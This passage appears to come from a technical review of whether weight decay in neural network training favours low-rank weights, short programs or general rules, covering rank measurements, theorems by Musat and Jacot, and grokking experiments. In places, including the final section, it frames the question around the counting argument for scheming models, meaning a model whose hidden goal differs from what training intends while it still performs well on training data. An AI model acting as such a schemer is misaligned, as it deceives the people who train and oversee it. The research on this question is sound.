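These differences in rank had little effect on performance, measured by perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely options the model has for the next token. With decay in the other layers at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. Decay mattered more in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Raising it there from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay at 0.1, improved perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

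The evidence for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model comes from its published weights, not a new training run. Its paired attention matrices were nearly balanced, so weight decay probably did act on their products much like a nuclear-norm penalty. But balanced matrices can still have full rank, so this does not show how much rank the model lost.

### Language models with up to 4 billion parameters

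Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on a larger scale and found much less compression. They used AdamW to train OLMo-2 and Llama-2 architectures with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, varying the weight decay. Stronger decay again lowered the rank of the attention products, but at the default coefficient of 0.1, the products in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model were close to full rank.

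"Full rank" here means the highest rank the architecture allows. The query-key product is a large square matrix, but its rank can't exceed the width of one attention head, which is usually far smaller. That limit exists before training starts, so weight decay can account only for any further reduction.

A coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product in the OLMo-2 model, while the value-projection product stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product hardly changed at coefficients up to 1.0. Above that, the rank collapsed and performance dropped significantly, so the collapsed and uncollapsed solutions were not equally good.

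The same weight decay coefficient of 0.1 had a visible effect in the 125-million-parameter model and almost none in the OLMo-2 model. The coefficient alone therefore does not determine how much rank a model keeps. The two experiments also differed in architecture, data and size.

Han and colleagues' search for the best weight decay bears on whether a developer would choose a value as strong as 1.0. They used two measures: the model's loss at the end of pretraining, the long initial phase in which it learns to predict text, and its performance on reasoning tasks after further training.

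| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for later reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In short training runs, the weight decay that halves the query-key rank can also be the best choice. In the longer run, the pretraining loss was 2.609 at a coefficient of 0.1 and 2.706 at 1.0, so a developer who wanted the lowest loss would keep the default of 0.1. Han and colleagues think the best value may fall further in even longer runs, but they have not tested this.

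### What weight decay does in a single pass

Researchers originally used weight decay to stop networks from overfitting when they trained on the same examples many times. Large language models are often pretrained on each piece of text only once, so overfitting is less of a danger. According to Han and colleagues, weight decay now mainly keeps training stable and helps it converge. Stronger decay still narrowed the gap between training and validation loss in their OLMo-2 models.

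One way to understand this role is to treat the weights as a moving average of past updates, an idea they take from Wang and Aitchison. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, an update made k steps ago now counts for (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of its original size. The weights therefore mostly reflect roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. A longer run may need to average over more steps, and so need a smaller λ, which would fit the results in the table.

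Developers who set weight decay for these reasons are not aiming for a particular rank, so any compression is a side effect. Better tuning for long runs may reduce it.

### Muon and other new optimisers

Most of these measurements used the AdamW optimiser, but several recent large models used Muon instead. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the Kimi K2 line among them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon takes a running average of the gradient for a whole weight matrix and sets all non-zero singular values of that average to 1, so weak directions in the update receive steps as large as strong ones. *MeqMuon* (2026) explains that developers apply Muon only to the matrices in hidden layers and use AdamW for the remaining parameters. The large-scale version of Muon also applies weight decay as a separate step that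 shrinks the weights.

Muon should make collapse less likely. Under SGD, weak parts of a product of matrices disappear because the gradient on them gets smaller as they shrink, and Muon restores the size of the update. Measurements in two papers are consistent with this. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that query, key and value matrices had a higher stable rank under Muon than under Adam throughout training. *Spectral Weight Decay* compared several optimisers at the same decay coefficient of 0.1. Networks trained with Muon or SOAP, which also treats each matrix as a whole, ended with higher effective ranks than those trained with the other optimisers.

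*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam at the same loss, for every loss below that of random guessing. Rank measurements from models trained with AdamW may therefore overstate how much compression to expect in models trained with Muon.

### Penalising rank directly

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value of a weight matrix by the same factor, which by itself leaves the effective rank unchanged. Low rank arises only through its interaction with the loss. In October 2026, *Spectral Weight Decay* introduced a version that subtracts the same amount from every singular value. If Z is the matrix after the optimiser's step, with singular value decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ, the rule is

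$$W = Z - \eta\lambda\,UV^\top$$

With ηλ = 0.01, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 1% in one step, while one of 0.02 shrinks by half. This shrinkage approximates a nuclear-norm penalty on each matrix, whether or not the network multiplies that matrix by another matrix.

In a Llama-style model with 257 million parameters, spectral weight decay with a coefficient of 0.7 reduced the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. In a model with 500 million parameters, the experimenters compressed the weights after training, allowing the loss to rise by 4%. They could make the model 1.89 times smaller after spectral weight decay but only 1.14 times smaller after ordinary weight decay, so ordinary decay had left little rank that they could remove within that limit.

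The effect also depends on when the pressure starts. The experimenters took a 124-million-parameter model already pretrained with ordinary decay and tried to lower its rank by training it briefly on another 32.8 million tokens. They needed a much larger coefficient to change the rank noticeably, and the loss rose more than when they used spectral decay from the start. Under Muon, lowering the rank raised the loss considerably even during pretraining.

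Low-rank pressure can make a network memorise fewer arbitrary facts. In one test, the experimenters gave random labels to 60% of a small set of handwritten digits. Networks trained with spectral decay memorised fewer of the wrong labels and were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on new digits than networks trained with ordinary weight decay. This fits the earlier calculation, in which weight decay removed a table of separate entries before a general rule. But the test used a special penalty and very noisy data, so it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining has an effect this large.

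### Estimating collapse in frontier models

The rank measurements by Han and colleagues come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the optimiser, learning rates or decay coefficients they use, and outsiders cannot examine the weights, so extending the measurements to those models means guessing both the settings and the effect of scale.

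If such a model used AdamW with a decay of 0.1, the OLMo-2 results suggest that its attention matrices kept most of the rank their architecture allows. A longer training run would favour weak decay, and Muon would tend to keep the rank higher still. Compression in the attention layers was therefore probably modest. However, much stronger decay could have halved the query-key rank, and a different architecture or schedule could also change the amount of compression, as it did between the 125-million-parameter model and OLMo-2.

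Less is known about neurons that vanish or merge, because none of these experiments counted them in a large language model. The image classifiers lost many neurons, but they were trained repeatedly on the same images, using SGD with high learning rates. A language model trained on a single pass through its data meets few of these conditions.

Anyone with enough computing power can check for compression in models with published weights, such as Kimi K2, by calculating the singular values of their weight matrices and searching for duplicate neurons. But to find out how much of any compression came from weight decay or gradient noise, researchers would have to retrain the model with different settings, which is affordable only for much smaller models.

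## Testing whether small weights mean a short algorithm

Description length appears in none of the thresholds for collapse, but weight decay could still favour short algorithms if, for some more general reason, networks with small weights tended to compute functions with short programs. Two recent theorems connect the size of a network's weights to the length of a program or the size of a circuit. Several experiments have also compared norm, rank and compressed size in trained networks.

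### Musat's theorem

Musat studies transformers that apply the same block of layers over and over. At each pass they add an empty position to their context, which serves as memory. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f. The smallest weights that compute f then satisfy

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f}\ \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

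where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. The left-hand side contains the squared norm, which is also what weight decay penalises. The smallest possible non-zero weight, of size δ, adds exactly 1 to it. For a function whose shortest program has a billion bits, the right-hand side is about 33 million, so the best network would have roughly 33 million non-zero weights if the formula were already accurate at that size.

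This theorem is the best available case for linking weight decay to description length. A training process that found the smallest weights that fit its data would also come close to finding the shortest program that fits. The networks involved are fairly ordinary. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program and store weights at a fixed precision. A language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers also works in a loop.

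Suppose that a network minimises its misfit to the data, measured in bits, plus λ times its squared norm, and that an ideal learner minimises the misfit plus the length of its program. Musat also proves that, with the right λ, the ratio of the total code length (misfit plus program length) of the network's function to the ideal learner's total approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. This λ makes each weight of the smallest size add about log₂ of the ideal total to the objective, so if that total were a billion bits, such a weight would have to reduce the misfit by about 30 bits to be worth keeping.

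### Turning a network into a program and back

One half of the proof shows that a network with only a few non-zero weights, say n, has a short program. Neurons with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so deleting them leaves at most about n neurons and matrices no larger than n by n. A program can then list the network. For each row of each matrix, it records the number of non-zero weights, followed by each one's column (log₂ n bits) and value (usually only a few bits). A fixed piece of code runs the network from this list. The whole program takes about n log₂ n bits plus some multiple of n. The shortest program, whose length is K bits, can't be longer than this one, so n can't be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

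The other half shows that a network can store a program using about that many weights. The network stores the information in the positions of its non-zero weights, not in their values. A 4 × 4 grid with three non-zero entries has 560 possible patterns, so the choice of pattern can store 9 bits, or three per non-zero weight. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid with 1,000 non-zero entries can store about 11 bits per non-zero weight, because each entry has more possible positions.

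The network also needs a way to read the grid. Musat adds two counters, one for the row and one for the column. In each counter, exactly one neuron is on at a time. Every pass through the loop reads one entry and moves the column counter forward, and at the end of a row the row counter moves too. This takes about 11 extra weights per row. Another set of weights, the same for every program, imitates a general-purpose computer and runs the program once the network has copied it into its context. As programs get longer, the grid has far fewer rows than non-zero entries, so the extra weights for reading it become negligible in comparison.

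A network built this way stores its program as data and interprets it slowly, one step per pass. The construction is a proof that small weights are enough, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent would find such a network.

### Jacot's bounds for circuits

Jacot proved a related result for ResNets that run once from input to output, with circuit size instead of program length. It uses the idea behind the measure R introduced earlier, which adds up each weight's size multiplied by its effect on the output.

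A rough calculation shows why a small R implies a small circuit. Let aᵢ be the contribution of weight i, so that R is the sum of the aᵢ. Now delete connections at random and scale up the survivors to keep the average output the same. If qᵢ controls how likely connection i is to survive, the squared error and the number of surviving connections are roughly

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{q_i}, \qquad \text{connections left} \le \sum_i q_i$$

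Choosing qᵢ = aᵢR/ε² gives an error of ε and leaves at most R²/ε² connections. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the network began with a million weights or a billion. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of R, and its bound is weaker by some logarithmic factors.

In the other direction, a network can imitate a circuit by taking the minimum of two numbers for AND, the maximum for OR and a change of sign for NOT. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these. But translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R only guarantees a circuit whose gate count is at most the square of the smallest circuit's, up to constants. If the smallest circuit had a million gates, the guarantee would allow one with a trillion. Jacot suspects that a gap this large arises only for functions whose smallest circuits have very irregular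 intermediate steps.

Unlike circuit size, R also depends on smoothness. A circuit needs few gates to compute an output that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but a ResNet needs ever larger values of R to approximate the jump more closely. This fits Belrose and Pope's point that networks are biased towards gradual changes in behaviour.

The main difficulty for weight decay is that it penalises the plain norm rather than R. It penalises the square of every weight, regardless of how much that weight matters to the output. Jacot chose R partly because the plain norm behaves badly in deep networks. In deep networks without residual connections, earlier theory links a small norm to a kind of low rank, not to small circuits.

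No one has proved that gradient descent minimises R, either. Jacot is hopeful because the average of several functions is little harder to compute than the functions themselves when γ, the rate at which circuits grow as the permitted error shrinks, is above 2. Problems with this property, called convexity, are often easier to optimise. Jacot infers a γ of about 18 for language models, well above 2.

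### Two goals a few bits apart

The simplicity argument depends on a difference between program lengths, but Musat's theorem is about a ratio. Suppose two models' shortest programs have about a billion bits each, most of them describing the world, and one program is 10 bits longer because its goal is more complicated. By the formula, those 10 bits correspond to about a third of one weight of the smallest size, out of 33 million. A gap of 10,000 bits would correspond to only about 320 weights.

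The theorem allows errors far larger than that. If the formula were accurate to within 1% at this size, the true minimum could differ from the formula's value by about 330,000 weights, or 10 million bits of program. The model with the longer program could then easily have the smaller norm. The theorem reliably ranks two functions only if one program is longer than the other by a fixed proportion, such as 10%, and both are long enough.

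The proof also doesn't show that the formula is accurate to 1% at realistic sizes. With the grid Musat uses, the stored weights alone number about 7.5 times K/log₂ K for a program of a million bits, 2.9 times for a billion bits and 2.1 times for a trillion. A better layout would lower these figures, so they are only upper limits on the true minimum, but they show how slowly the ratio may approach 1.

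The result about training objectives has the same limitation. Musat points out that the network and the ideal learner need not learn the same function. Their total code lengths agree only in ratio, so they can still differ by millions of bits, and a different goal could fit within that difference.

### Fixed precision

The proof relies heavily on the fixed step δ. It makes every non-zero weight add at least a fixed amount to the norm, so minimising the norm means using few non-zero weights. Without a smallest step, a network could keep lowering its norm by spreading the same computation over more and smaller weights.

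Real networks also store weights with a limited number of bits, and Musat cites this in support of the assumption. However, the usual number formats are floating-point, so the gaps between neighbouring values shrink near zero. In bfloat16, a common format for training, the smallest ordinary positive number is about 10⁻³⁸. A weight of that size adds almost nothing to the norm, so in practice the norm doesn't measure how many weights are non-zero. The theorem fits better with networks whose weights can take only a few evenly spaced values, such as −1, 0 and 1. Researchers have trained language models with such weights, but most models don't use them.

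### Drawing weights at random

The theorem concerns the single smallest network for each function. Some defenders of the counting argument instead count all the weight settings that compute a function. The ideal version of this count is the universal prior, which halves a program's probability for every extra bit, like the random tape described earlier. Musat doubts that random small weights would reproduce this prior in looped networks.

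Suppose we draw every weight of a very large looped network independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the network gets larger, the chance of a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output, because output requires at least one neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network rarely line up this way. With an expected 100 non-zero weights among a billion, Musat's bound puts the chance of any output at no more than 2 in 100,000.

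These results don't rule out that distributions of the first kind favour short programs among networks with large norms, and Musat notes that Mingard and colleagues found evidence of such a preference in networks without loops. But Musat's theorem about minimum norms cannot provide the prior that the counting argument requires.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

A trained network probably has a much larger norm than it needs to compute its function. Musat's best networks consist almost entirely of zeros, and setting any non-zero weight to zero would change what they compute. Trained networks, by contrast, rarely contain many exact zeros, and Yunis could delete half the singular values in most matrices with little loss of performance. AdamW also does not exactly minimise a loss plus a norm. In the earlier modular division experiment, the norm rose while the network was learning the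 general rule.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tried to train for short descriptions directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, they proved that transformers can have training objectives whose minimum matches the best possible compression of any data set, up to a constant, as the transformers grow. They then built an objective that ordinary gradient methods can work with and tested it on an algorithmic task. A solution they constructed by hand was highly compressible, generalised well and scored well on the objective, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find solutions like it. If training misses short algorithms even when the objective rewards them, then showing that short algorithms score well at the minimum of a weight-decay objective is little evidence that training will find them.

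Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small recurrent networks that already solved a task perfectly and tested whether they would still do so after further optimisation under different penalties. Each task was to predict the next symbol in a simple artificial language, such as strings of matched parentheses. The optimiser was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and architecture and keeps the best networks. One penalty was the sum of squared weights, as in weight decay. Another was the number of bits needed to describe the network, with each weight written as a fraction.

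| Language | Perfect network (bits) | After bit penalty | After squared-weight penalty | Excess test loss with squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 139 | 139 | 600 | 11.4% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 241 | 241 | 602 | 3.2% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 1,140 | 10.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2,248 | 21.3% |
| Nested addition | 967 | 431 | 1,200 | 1.4% |
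| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 1,330 | 21.0% |

Penalising squared weights led to a network that took more bits to describe in every case. The difference was smaller when the architecture stayed fixed. In that setting, the network for matched parentheses grew from 113 bits to 408, and its test loss was only 1.2% above the optimum. Gradient descent with a squared-weight penalty also moved networks away from the perfect solutions.

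One reason is that a small number can take many bits to write. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 rather than 1/10). Musat's fixed step rules out such weights, so the experiment does not contradict the theorem, but it shows what can happen without fixed precision.

The longer networks also fitted the training data slightly better than the perfect ones, by up to 5.9%. They had learned chance patterns in the sample, which a stronger penalty might have prevented. The experiment is therefore not a clean test of the simplicity premise, which concerns solutions that perform equally well. It does show that a penalty on squared weights can fail to preserve a short solution when a longer one fits slightly better.

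Gradient descent cannot use the bit penalty, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes the resulting loss surface as "hostile to gradient methods", whereas squared weights produce a smooth surface. Weight decay is easy to optimise partly because it ignores how many bits a weight takes to write, and that ease is one reason developers use it.

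### Compressed size and the local learning coefficient

The link between compressed size and the local learning coefficient has better experimental support. Urdshals and colleagues first derived it in theory. They considered sending n data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture, by describing the weights and then encoding the data using the network's predictions. They proved that some code has a total length that exceeds the ideal by about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a network with 1,000 weights, a λ of 100 and a million data points, the excess is about 2,000 bits. The textbook formula, which assumes that every weight matters separately, gives about 10,000.

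In this code the architecture acts as the language, so a short description need not mean a short program. The proof also assumes that the architecture can represent the true source of the data exactly.

The team used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They estimated λ and ran the rounding test described earlier on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. The number of values that each weight needed rose almost in a straight line with λ. In each fit, λ accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), but the team left some checkpoints out of the fits.

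Other ways of compressing the models gave weaker results. When the team removed the smallest singular values from selected matrices, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress. But the relationship was looser, and in the largest model it levelled off late in training. When they removed whole attention heads, the loss changed too erratically for a comparison.

The high R² partly reflects the experiment's design. Each line follows one model through training, during which both λ and the compressed size mostly rose. Any two quantities that rise steadily together will be strongly correlated. Comparing separately trained models that had reached the same loss would be more convincing. The results also don't support the idea that models become simpler as they train, since later checkpoints performed better but were harder to compress. Every model in the family had its own fixed training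 settings, so the experiment can't show whether more weight decay would have lowered λ.

### Small transformers that learned arithmetic

Arithmetic tasks allow a more direct comparison between program length and rank, because the shortest program is known to be very short. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers to compute the remainder when x + y, xy or x² + y² is divided by 97. Xu used three sizes of transformer, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, and trained each with five strengths of weight decay, from 0.1 to 1.0. All 15 networks learned the tasks, with mean accuracies above 97% on new examples.

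Xu then took the change in each weight matrix between the start and end of training and kept only its 64 strongest directions. This is half the full rank for the two smaller models, whose width is 128, and a quarter for the largest. Mean accuracy fell to about 1%, the level of guessing. Results varied more when Xu applied this cut only to the shared layers and left the embeddings and output layers alone.

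| Model | Accuracy after cutting, decay 0.1 | Accuracy after cutting, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 315,000 parameters | 67% | 3.5% |
| 580,000 parameters | 87% | 3.3% |
| 2.2 million parameters | 74% | 8.2% |

Stronger weight decay made truncation much more harmful. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if weight decay produced low-rank matrices, and it shows that matrices of nearly full rank can implement an algorithm that fits in a one-line program.

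Another explanation is possible, because Xu truncated the change in the weights and not the final weights. Every network starts with random matrices, which have full rank. The smallest model took about 157,000 steps to learn the tasks at the weakest decay and 25,000 at the strongest. At the learning rate Xu used, either combination of decay and steps shrinks a weight that the data do not support to less than a millionth of its starting size. The change in a matrix is then roughly the learned pattern minus the random starting matrix, so keeping only half the directions of that change brings back part of the random matrix.

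The measurements fit this explanation. In most of Xu's networks, about half of the directions in a matrix's change accounted for 90% of its squared size, and 77 to 80% accounted for 99%. These figures are close to the 51% and 77% expected in a large square matrix of independent random numbers. Stronger decay would also make the learned pattern smaller compared with the random start, so truncation would do more damage. Truncating the final matrices directly would show how much of the effect comes from the algorithm.

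Xu also found that the path of training was simple in the sense of having few dimensions. Five directions in the space of all the weights, calculated from saved checkpoints, were enough to recover 93 to 99% of the original accuracy. Xu calls this a compact representation, but each direction is a list as long as the network's full set of weights. For the smallest model, the five directions contain about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 315,000 in the finished network. A path with few dimensions therefore doesn't imply a small compressed size.

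### Which links hold, and where

| Link | Networks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared norm and shortest program | Looped, with fixed precision | Proved as a ratio, in the limit of infinite complexity |
| Small R and small circuit | ResNets | Proved, but the circuit may be the square of the smallest |
| Low learning coefficient and small compressed size | Pythia language models | Strong correlation during training |
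| Penalty on squared weights and short description | Small recurrent networks | Descriptions got longer |
| Short program and low rank | Small transformers trained on arithmetic | Changes in weights had high rank; the cause is unclear |

Together, these results do not show that weight decay leads to short programs, because they relate different measures in different kinds of network. Only Musat's proof starts from the plain norm and reaches a conclusion about program length, and it does not cover the path training takes. For an ordinary transformer trained with AdamW, nobody has shown that stronger weight decay leads to a function with a shorter program, even when two candidate programs differ greatly in length.

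## Testing whether weight decay chooses between two working solutions

Experiments can show which solution training will reach, whereas theorems about the smallest possible weights do not. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general rule. Both solutions handle every training example correctly, so the switch shows what weight decay can do when training performance is equal.

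### Memorising and generalising in modular addition

Researchers usually study grokking with modular arithmetic. A common task is to give the remainder of a + b after division by 113, where a and b run from 0 to 112. That makes 12,769 questions. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on this task using AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of 1.0, ten times the typical value for large language models. In a run they picked at random, accuracy on the training questions was perfect by step 200, but loss on the test questions began to fall only at about step 3,500. The network generalised well by step 6,000.

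The general rule treats each number as an angle. The network places a and b on a circle, adds the two angles and gives each possible answer c the score

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k runs over a few whole numbers. If a is 100 and b is 50, the right answer is 37. Then a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, some of the cosines are usually well below 1.

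### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain the switch by how much weight norm each solution needs. They treat the network as containing two circuits (parts that each do one job), one that memorises and one that applies the general rule. Each produces logits, the scores a network gives to the possible answers before turning them into probabilities. An efficient circuit produces large logits with a small weight norm.

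Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by raising the logit of the right answer, making it more confident. That usually requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes weights to be smaller. Raising the logit requires a smaller increase in weight norm in the more efficient circuit, so gradient descent strengthens that circuit while the other shrinks.

The switch comes late only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. The team reproduced the delay in a simulation with two lookup tables. One gave right answers everywhere and had a norm of 1 at full strength, while the other gave wrong answers to new questions and had a norm of 2. The test loss stayed high throughout when they raised the first table's norm to 4, and there was no delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

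Weight decay does not necessarily remove the less efficient circuit. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, producing an output of size w requires a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ), the same exponent as for a product of κ weights. If κ is 2 or more, the norm is smallest when the more efficient circuit produces the whole output. The simulation used a κ of 1.2, where the norm is smallest when both circuits contribute, with the general circuit producing eight times as much output as the memorising one.

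The squared norm a solution needs can also depend on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, whereas the general circuit already answers new examples correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing the same logits takes a squared norm of 0.02 per training item for memorising and 40 in total for the general rule. Memorising then needs 20 for 1,000 items and 100 for 5,000, so weight decay favours memorising on the smaller dataset and the general rule on the larger one. The switch happens at 2,000 items, the critical dataset size.

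With D items and a decay of strength γ, the two penalties differ by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(0.02\,D - 40)$$

Stronger decay makes this difference larger but cannot change its sign. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical dataset size would be the same at every strength of decay.

### Ungrokking and partial grokking

To measure the weight norm that memorising requires, the team trained networks on random labels, which no general rule can predict. The norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of examples. In networks that had learned the general rule, the norm did not rise, although it varied a lot with the random starting weights.

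They also predicted that a network would lose the general rule if its training set shrank below the critical size, and called this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other questions fell close to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop came at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. They repeated the test on nine other tasks, including arithmetic with permutations, and many of those networks lost their rule too.

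Near the critical size, the two circuits might balance. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training questions, at least six ended with only partial generalisation, one of which reached 83% test accuracy. Another run, with 1,532 questions, stayed at about 55% for ten million steps before its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%.

Ungrokking is especially informative about the simplicity premise because the solution with the smaller norm has the longer description. A program for addition modulo 113 needs about a dozen characters, or roughly 100 bits, while a list of answers to 390 unrelated questions takes about 2,700 bits. The networks still moved from the rule to the memorised answers, as the efficiency account predicts when memorising takes less norm. This does not contradict Musat's theorem, which applies only in the limit of very long programs.

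The starting point also mattered. Networks that already had the rule kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 questions. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the two numbers should be similar, so the order of learning probably had some effect. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

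### Grokking with and without weight decay

Other studies support a strong role for decay in some settings. The one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) did not grok at all without it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the delay between memorising and generalising:

$$\text{delay} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{memorising}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{general}}\|^2}$$

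Here η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, so halving the decay doubles the delay. The formula matched the trends in 293 training runs, though AdamW shrank the norm somewhat faster than the rate ηλ. While the networks were memorising, their squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times its value after the switch.

More weight decay doesn't always make grokking more likely. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a sweep of decay coefficients for a 12,000-parameter model trained on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% at a coefficient of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0, where decay prevented the network from learning.

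In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the rule that turns errors into weight updates. Every network fitted its training data, but under four of the rules test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data. Those networks' weights in directions that did not affect their training answers had a norm of 26 to 135, compared with 5.3 to 8.5 under the rules that led to grokking. This fits the idea that weight decay removes weights the data do not support, unless the update rule keeps them large.

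However, networks can generalise without weight decay. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a two-layer network did so on modular addition after training on 80% of the questions. Varma and colleagues already knew of such cases and accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has another bias that acts similarly to decay and adds to its effect.

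*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why decay often seems necessary. After a network has memorised its data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits. Eventually the right answer's logit is so far above the others that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and the gradient on the right answer vanishes. Learning then stops before the general rule has formed. Decay prevents this by limiting the logits. When the team replaced the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors, networks grokked without decay while their weight norm rose substantially.

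Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on either the absolute values of the weights or the sum of singular values. Both led to delayed generalisation, and the Euclidean norm of the weights increased under the absolute-value penalty. In a simpler problem, where the right answer was a list of mostly zeros, training found it with the absolute-value penalty but could not with ordinary weight decay. Whether a penalty favours the right solution thus depends on whether the penalty has a low value for that solution.

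The delay itself may depend partly on how fast a model memorises relative to how fast it generalises. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long transformers of different sizes took to memorise random labels and to learn modular division. Small models learned the rule first, even when they had room to memorise all the answers. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became as fast as generalising. This helps explain why networks memorise first, but not why they later replace a solution that already works.

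These results show that decay can move a network from one working solution to another, but when a network groks under decay, the reason is not necessarily that the rule had a smaller norm. Ungrokking is better evidence for that explanation, because efficiency predicted both the direction of the change and roughly when it would occur. But the drop was the same at every strength of decay, so the experiment does not rule out a cause that acts without decay.

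### Delayed generalisation in language models

Evidence from pretraining is weaker, because language models see most of their text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. Performance on some groups of test questions rose long after the loss on related training text had levelled off, but the groups improved at different times rather than all at once.

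In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the OLMoE researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. In five of the six suitable tests, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on other sentences.

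Neither team varied weight decay, so their results show that generalisation can lag behind but not that decay causes it. Varma and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment by Singh and colleagues, whose models could answer either from examples in the prompt or from facts stored in their weights. Models trained without decay gradually switched from using the examples to using stored facts, while those trained with decay continued to rely strongly on the examples.

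### Two rules that agree on every training example

A schemer, unlike a memorising network, would also do well on new questions from the same source as the training data. A closer comparison therefore needs two rules that give the same answers on all data from that source and differ only on other data.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built such a case with strings of brackets. A model could classify a string by checking whether it had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by checking whether the brackets were also properly nested. Every training string passed both tests or failed both. The team trained 270 small transformers to at least 99% accuracy, then tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((".

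The rule that weight decay favoured depended on the network's depth. In networks with one or three layers, decay made the counting rule more common. With two layers, it favoured the nesting rule, which has the longer definition because it adds a condition at every position in the string. A fixed preference for short descriptions would not predict this reversal. The team concludes that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings.

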